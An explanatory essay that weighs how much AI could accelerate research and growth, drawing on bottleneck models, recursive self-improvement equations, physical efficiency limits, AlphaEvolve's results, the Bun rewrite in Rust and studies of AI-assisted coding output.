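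Even that may be too high, because much of the third pays for buildings, telescopes and other things that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks makes progress 1.44 times as fast. The gain would still be large if it lasted. Jones uses 1.8 per cent a year for past productivity growth, and 1.44 times that is 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, people would be about 47 times as rich as today, compared with 15 times at the old rate.

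AI could also take over tasks that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to that case, assuming that θ is −1 and that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending. Each entry shows how many times faster progress becomes.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
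| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25 per cent | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90 per cent | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |

On these assumptions, no AI, however brilliant, can make progress ten times as fast unless it takes over more than half of what researchers now do. Jones and Amodei would therefore have to settle how much of that work AI can take over. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, rather than a tool for analysing data. That would put biology near the bottom of the table. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

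There is some evidence that bottlenecks are as strong as the table assumes. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found it was about −1 for the typical field. However, that work compared the people in research teams, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. Jones also points out that his computer needs a minute for a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. AlphaFold was a similarly huge improvement at one task, and he thinks it did not by itself make drug design much faster. But each of these tools took over a narrow set of tasks, so they support the top row of the table and give little indication of whether the bottom row is right.

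The model also measures everything in money. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can hire more people, but spending more won't make its mice age faster. Where waiting limits the research, the gains could be smaller than those in the table.

### When physical inputs are fixed

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording makes a similar argument about the whole economy. He gives the example of a baseball batter, who would benefit from predicting the ball's path better but would still miss some balls even with infinite intelligence, because his arms can move only so fast. Kording thinks most work combines intelligence with physical inputs in this way. A factory with perfect control software still needs machines, and a company with an excellent idea for a drug still has to test it on patients. If the physical inputs stay fixed, each increase in intelligence helps less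 than the one before, and the results eventually level off.

The level at which they do so depends on the physical inputs, so a second factory would raise it. It also depends on how well people already use those inputs. A concert pianist and a beginner have similar hands, but the pianist can do far more with them. One of Kording's readers suggests that robots may be like the beginner, with bodies that could already do much more under better control. If so, more intelligence would also increase the supply of physical work. Kording accepts that the answer depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs, which he says nobody is measuring. His interactive version of the model can produce anything from explosive growth to almost no change.

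Other sceptics argue that skill takes practice in the real world. Reading every book about the violin doesn't teach someone to play it, and a system that had read every paper in biology might not know how to keep a delicate cell culture alive. Amodei accepts part of this and writes that intelligent agents need to act in the world to learn.

A machine might need less practice than a person, and once one machine had a skill, engineers could copy it to others. Some practice can also take place inside a computer. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But its programmers could reproduce the rules of Go exactly, which nobody can do for laboratory work. We don't know how much physical practice a very able reasoner would need.

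### Can better thinking shorten the experiments?

A better reasoner might need fewer experiments. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds and exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. If she tests them one at a time, she will need about 500 tests on average. If she can mix compounds without spoiling their effects, she can test half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on. She will find it in at most ten tests, because ten halvings are enough to separate 1,024 possibilities. No plan that uses only yes-or-no results can guarantee success in fewer than ten.

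Some direct evidence supports this reply. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, where every move is a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as a typical successful player, though the games are far simpler than a laboratory. Better ideas can also make trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and he expects other very effective treatments to move quickly too.

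Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that biologists once spent months or years measuring, and does so far more accurately than decades of physical modelling did. But it was trained on shapes that biologists had already measured in many experiments. Nobody has a comparable simulation of a whole patient, so Amodei's suggestion that better models might reduce the need for clinical trials is only a hope at present.

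Researchers can also work in parallel. Suppose five experiments each take a month, and each yes-or-no result determines the next experiment. Done in order, they take five months. A laboratory with enough money could start every experiment that might be needed at once, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 in all, and finish in one month. With a chain of 20 experiments, it would have to run about a million. The method also fails if an experiment needs something physical from the one before, such as an animal bred in it. Parallel work is much more useful for separate projects. Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, but he bases this on examples and his own experience as a biologist.

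Finally, researchers can work on removing the bottleneck itself. Reading DNA used to be so slow and expensive that it limited what geneticists could study. Engineers then cut the cost by several orders of magnitude with new instruments and chemistry, which is strong evidence that ingenuity can remove a bottleneck. But this took a couple of decades, and once reading DNA was cheap, working out what the genes do became the slow part.

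### Why ideas may get harder to find

Research can slow down even when researchers have better tools, because they tend to make the easy discoveries first. The best-known measurement concerns Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) estimated that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

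New knowledge can also make later discoveries harder. Benjamin Jones has argued that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master only a shrinking share of it. AI systems might not have this problem, since one system can learn material from every field.

How bad the decline in research productivity looks depends on the unit of measurement, as it did with chess ratings. If each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did 40 years ago, productivity measured in doublings has fallen by a factor of 18. But doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million, so each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher did at the start.

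The figure of 18 also counts people from roughly the same range of ability. It shows that a chip company needs many more researchers than it used to, but it can't show how many it would need if each were far more intelligent.

### Machines that improve machines

The difficulty of new ideas matters most for AI research, because there the results can increase the supply of researchers. Ord describes this loop with an equation that several recent models share:

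rate of improvement = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and k is a constant. With the same computing power, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. But doubling the researchers makes research only 2^λ times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, research becomes about 1.5 times as fast. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

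If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8. The table shows both cases, with r = 1 for comparison, assuming the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

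When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Returns diminish, but A has no ceiling and eventually rises with the fifth power of time, which is much faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equation gives an infinite A after about 7.7 years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity, and takes a singularity as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then.

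One reason it must stop is that improvement comes in steps. Someone has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen by any given date, and each step adds a finite amount.

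In the example with r = 1.2, the eleventh doubling would take three months. Suppose each generation brings one doubling and nobody can produce a generation in less than three months. From then on, A would double four times a year, growing 16-fold annually. That is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, and it would continue only until A approached some other limit.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. AI systems can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If growth does accelerate, he expects it to settle into fast exponential growth and then level off. He also warns that A measures efficiency, so strictly speaking the equation describes an explosion in the supply of AI labour. It leaves out gains in the systems' intelligence, which could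 make the loop stronger.

### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In Ord's terms, this would mean that r is greater than 1.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Between about 2023 and 2025, research effort at the leading companies roughly tripled each year, and the efficiency of AI algorithms tripled too. They take this to mean that 1 per cent more effort eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency. The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency is multiplied by 2.7. If x is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one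 more point on the index, the loop sustains itself when

1 × 6.5 × x > 1

so x has to be more than about 0.15. In other words, each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close the companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers little or no clear benefit. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. The 9 per cent is an average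 over more than a year, so the latest points may have added more.

This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers surveyed elsewhere reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But by one estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI systems earn, which companies can spend on more computing power.

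The pace of AI progress won't settle how much greater ability would speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an infection, that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

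Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so they may run short of computing power for experiments however many ideas they have. AI systems may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If a program already uses a chip at half its possible speed, for example, improving the program can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest. Two of them wrote in a July 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long period of rapid acceleration.

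An acceleration might also be limited to a few fields. A computer can check whether a new algorithm is faster, and an AI system can try thousands of versions in a day. AI systems could therefore improve very quickly at designing algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at developing new drugs for lack of data.

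## Where is there still room for practical gains?

An AI system that can try thousands of versions of an algorithm in a day won't achieve much if the algorithm is already nearly perfect. In some fields, engineers can use physics or mathematics to calculate the best possible result, so they know how far they are from it.

| Technology | Performance now | Best possible | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
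| Error-correcting codes | The best codes need about 1 per cent more signal power than the minimum | The minimum power (Shannon limit) | About 1 per cent |
| A route through 1.9 million towns | At most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest route | The shortest route | At most 0.05 per cent |
| Wind turbines | Good ones capture 45 to 50 per cent of the wind's energy | 59.3 per cent (Betz limit) | 1.2 to 1.3 times as much energy |
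| Solar cells with one light-absorbing material | About 29 per cent in the laboratory, 22 to 25 per cent in panels on sale | About 34 per cent | 1.2 times the laboratory record, about 1.4 to 1.5 times ordinary panels |
| Energy used in computing | About 4 × 10^-13 joules per arithmetic operation on an AI chip | About 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit (Landauer's limit) | Over 100 million times, if an operation erased only one bit |

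An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry, and the best codes almost reach his limit when they work on millions of bits at once. Collecting that many bits would take too long on a phone, so it may need 10 to 30 per cent more power than the minimum, though part of that gap is unavoidable for short messages.

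The route in the table visits nearly every town in the world and is about 7.5 million kilometres long. Nobody knows the shortest route, but mathematicians have proved that it is at most about 3,500 kilometres shorter than this one, so even a superintelligence couldn't shorten the route by more than 0.05 per cent.

Computing has much more room for improvement, but the amount is harder to measure. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erased a thousand, the energy used could fall roughly 100,000-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase each bit. Ordinary transistors can't get close to that limit because such a weak signal would be lost in the random motion caused by heat. Reaching it would take a different kind of machine.

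### Why a solar cell wastes most of the light

Light arrives in packets called photons, and blue photons carry more energy than red ones. In a solar cell, a photon has to knock an electron across an energy gap, whose size depends on the material. In silicon the gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV). A photon with less energy than the gap passes through and contributes nothing. A photon with more energy frees one electron, but the electron quickly loses the excess as heat. A silicon cell therefore gets at most about 1.1 eV from any photon.

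Suppose three photons with energies of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 eV, or 4.8 eV in all, hit a silicon cell. The cell gets nothing from the weakest and at most 1.1 eV from each of the others, 46 per cent of the total. A material with a smaller band gap would catch the weakest photon but waste more of the strongest. A larger gap would waste less of the strongest but could miss the 1.5 eV photon as well.

Sunlight contains photons of many energies, and silicon loses about half of their energy in these two ways. The cell must also give off some light, as any warm object that absorbs light does, and this lowers its voltage. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out how these losses limit a cell's efficiency. With the best possible gap, about 1.3 eV, a cell in ordinary sunlight can turn about 34 per cent of the energy into electricity.

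### Getting around a limit

That limit applies to a single material with one gap. Engineers can exceed it by stacking two materials. The top layer has a large gap, so it gets more energy from the strong photons and lets weaker ones through to a layer with a smaller gap. If the top layer in the example has a gap of 1.7 eV, it takes 1.7 eV from the strongest photon, the silicon below takes 1.1 eV from the middle one, and the share rises from 46 to 58 per cent.

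In 2025 the best solar cells with a layer of perovskite (a family of crystals) on top of silicon converted nearly 35 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, just above the limit for a single material. The limit is about 45 per cent for two layers and about 68 per cent for an unlimited number of layers in ordinary sunlight. The main difficulty is that perovskites wear out much faster than silicon.

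Other limits leave similar room for gains. The Betz limit exists because a turbine that stopped the air completely would block the wind behind it. But the limit applies to each square metre the blades sweep, so a turbine with blades twice as long can capture four times as much energy. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information. A computer that could run its steps backwards instead of erasing them could in principle use less, though nobody has built a useful one.

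Technologies can improve in price as well as efficiency. Between 2010 and 2020 the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent, while the efficiency of typical panels rose only from about 15 to 20 per cent. Someone who looked only at the physical limit on efficiency would have missed most of the gain.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the most promising ones. It therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the results.

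Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AI system of that name discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, a small percentage of a very large amount. The system also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, but this shortened the training by only 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

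Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in roughly 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. Where it only matched the best known answer, that answer may be the best possible, or a better one may still be undiscovered.

Matrix multiplication shows how hard it can be to tell whether there is still room for improvement. Much of computing consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To multiply two four-by-four matrices, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

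The number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n tables grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best proven value from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). Their proof depends on choosing a large set of numbers well. About 60 per cent of the improvement came from finding a way to handle about 7 million of these numbers, where earlier researchers had used about 25,000. The rest came from using AlphaEvolve to improve their search program.

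Ignoring fixed overhead, the new value of ω would cut the number of steps for tables with a million rows and columns by about 0.2 per cent. It makes no difference in practice, because methods of this kind have so much overhead that nobody uses them. If ω could be 2, the number of steps for the same tables might fall by more than 99 per cent, again before overhead. Dupont and colleagues point out that every improvement in the past 40 years has relied on the same basic technique. The improvements may now be tiny because that technique is nearly exhausted, rather than because matrix multiplication is close to its ceiling.

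Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later results, which the company and its customers reported themselves. Google now uses the system regularly to design its AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also helped improve a neural network that looks for workable ways to run an electricity grid, raising its success rate from 14 to over 88 per cent, but this doesn't show that any grid wastes less power.

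FM Logistic, a delivery and warehousing company, improved its routes by 10.4 per cent, even though specialists can already plan a route through nearly two million towns almost perfectly. A company's planners face rules and delays that the pure mathematical problem leaves out, and they may not be using the best methods, so the company's planning could still improve when the mathematics hardly can. The saving was small in absolute terms, at just over 15,000 kilometres a year. The routes must therefore have totalled only about 150,000 kilometres, which one or two long-distance lorries could cover.

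### Designs that worked in the laboratory

A program that scores well in a simulation may still fail in the real world, but AlphaEvolve has passed at least one physical test. It designed circuits for simulating molecules on Google's quantum processor, Willow, and Google DeepMind reports that these circuits had a tenth of the error of earlier designs.

Protein design shows more practical promise. In January 2025 a team that included the biochemist David Baker reported using an AI system to design small proteins, not taken from any animal, that bind and block toxins from cobras and related snakes. The researchers made some of the proteins in the laboratory, selected those that bound tightly, and gave them to mice along with a normally lethal dose of toxin. Most or all of the mice survived, depending on the toxin and the dose. This is still far from a treatment for people, because a real bite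 contains many toxins at once and nobody had yet tested the proteins in humans.

Nobody can calculate how much proteins could be improved, the way engineers can for a wind turbine. A protein is a chain of building blocks of 20 types, so there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 blocks, and only a tiny fraction of them have ever occurred in living things. Most would do nothing useful, but there is no reason to expect the best protein for a particular job to be among those that evolved, especially when the job, such as neutralising cobra venom in a hospital, never shaped any animal's evolution.

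### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI systems can also do familiar work much faster. People download Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code would have taken a small team a year.

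In May 2026 Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, July 2026). He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another fixed the mistakes they found.

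The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two of the rewrite's 11 days, and that nothing worked at that point. Fixing about 1,600 errors that stopped the code from running took roughly another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent making the new version pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks.

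The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says that in reality nobody would have done it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which his team has since corrected. It leaks far less memory and runs 2 to 5 per cent faster.

Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, but some of it is easy to check. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which showed that the new version was already running on people's computers.

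The port is strong evidence that AI can save an enormous amount of labour when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. It is weaker evidence for work that has no finished program to copy. Genewein and colleagues include the port among the jobs that could become cheap even if AI models got no more able. If the cost fell fourfold a year, as they think it could, it would be less than three dollars after eight years.

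### More code than software

A million-line change made Bun somewhat faster and more reliable for its users. The same gap between activity and results appears across the software industry.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The figures below are for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

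| What developers produced | Times as much as without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Releases rose by only 30 per cent because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and publish the result. Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink at each stage to estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort. Their estimate corresponds to θ = −3 in Benjamin Jones's formula for research, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 he often assumes. With θ = −3, a millionfold gain at one of the two equally important tasks in the earlier example would raise the total only to 1.26, not to about 2.

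Even software that gets released may not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, most clearly in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

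In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The company came close to the target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and doubled after about nine months of use.

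Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check. Automatic reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also reports that reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers undid or repaired changes no more often than before. That is reassuring, although some faults take years to appear.

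These developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper limit than an average.

### Low returns, or slow adaptation?

The studies show low returns to producing more code, since 17 times as much code produced only 1.3 times as many releases. This doesn't establish that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns, because writing code is only part of a good engineer's work. The stages that held back releases were mostly judgement, such as deciding what to build and whether a change was safe. A more able system could do that work too, and we can't use these studies to estimate the gains from better judgement.

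Some direct evidence also points to slow adaptation. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output kept rising as developers gained experience with AI. The gains were largest in code begun since 2022 and very small in older code. They compare this with companies' adoption of computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work and taught people new skills. On this view, part of the gap between code and releases will close even if AI doesn't improve.

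Bun is an example of how that could happen. Sumner had copies of Claude review the million new lines of code instead of asking his colleagues to read them. He also checked the code with a large set of tests, and changed the instructions when he saw the same mistake recurring. Few companies have tests as thorough as Bun's, but they could write them with help from AI.

Slow adaptation explains the app marketplaces less well. People have a fixed number of hours in a day, and a new app mostly competes with the ones they already use. If there is little demand for more apps, better engineers won't create it, and solving the remaining problems in apps would be worth little. That conclusion wouldn't extend to batteries or medicines, because people would use more of them if they were better or cheaper.

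The results so far therefore fit slow adaptation better than low returns to intelligence, at least inside companies. A fairer test would come once AI does most of the reviewing. If releases still hardly rose, and companies got little more from each one, the case for low returns would be much stronger.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Noah Smith describes two further sources of gain on Noahpinion that don't require a machine to reason better than people do. One is know-how scattered among many workers. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, could explain exactly how the company makes them, because hundreds of people each know a few tricks, some perhaps without realising it. He thinks this is why rivals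 haven't been able to steal the method.

Smith gives a similar account of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning how to separate them cheaply. He imagines an American refinery that equips its workers with cameras and sensor gloves and puts instruments throughout the plant. An AI system would study the recordings and suggest small changes, and the refinery would keep those that worked. If this succeeded, companies that had fallen behind could catch up much faster.

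Smith offers no measurements of how well this proposal works. The nearest evidence comes from office work, where he and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped less experienced workers most, as one would expect if the tools pass on habits that good workers had learned. But those workers type most of what they do, so a record already exists. A camera may not capture how hard a technician presses on a mirror or why she stopped polishing. Each suggested change would also still have to be tried in a real furnace or tank of chemicals, which would run at its usual speed.

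### Patterns too complex to explain

The other source of gain is cloud laws, Smith's term for patterns too complex for people to state. Language is one example, and he hopes to find others in physical processes such as turbulence and plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas inside a fusion reactor), as well as in economics and politics. Smith sees this as a reason to doubt Chollet's view that people with good tools can get most of a machine's advantages. People who work together have to explain their ideas to each other, so they couldn't share a pattern that nobody can explain.

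This idea has better evidence than the one about know-how. Like language models, AlphaFold and GraphCast rely on patterns that they learned from data and that nobody has written out as a theory. People can test the predictions without understanding how they were made.

These systems all learned about things that behave much the same from year to year, whereas economies change, partly because people react to predictions about them. Smith's examples also can't show how common such patterns are, since researchers tend to hear about the fields where the method worked. In turbulence, at least, engineers can test the method fairly cheaply by training a model on measurements from one set of wind-tunnel tests and checking whether it predicts the next set better than their present equations do.
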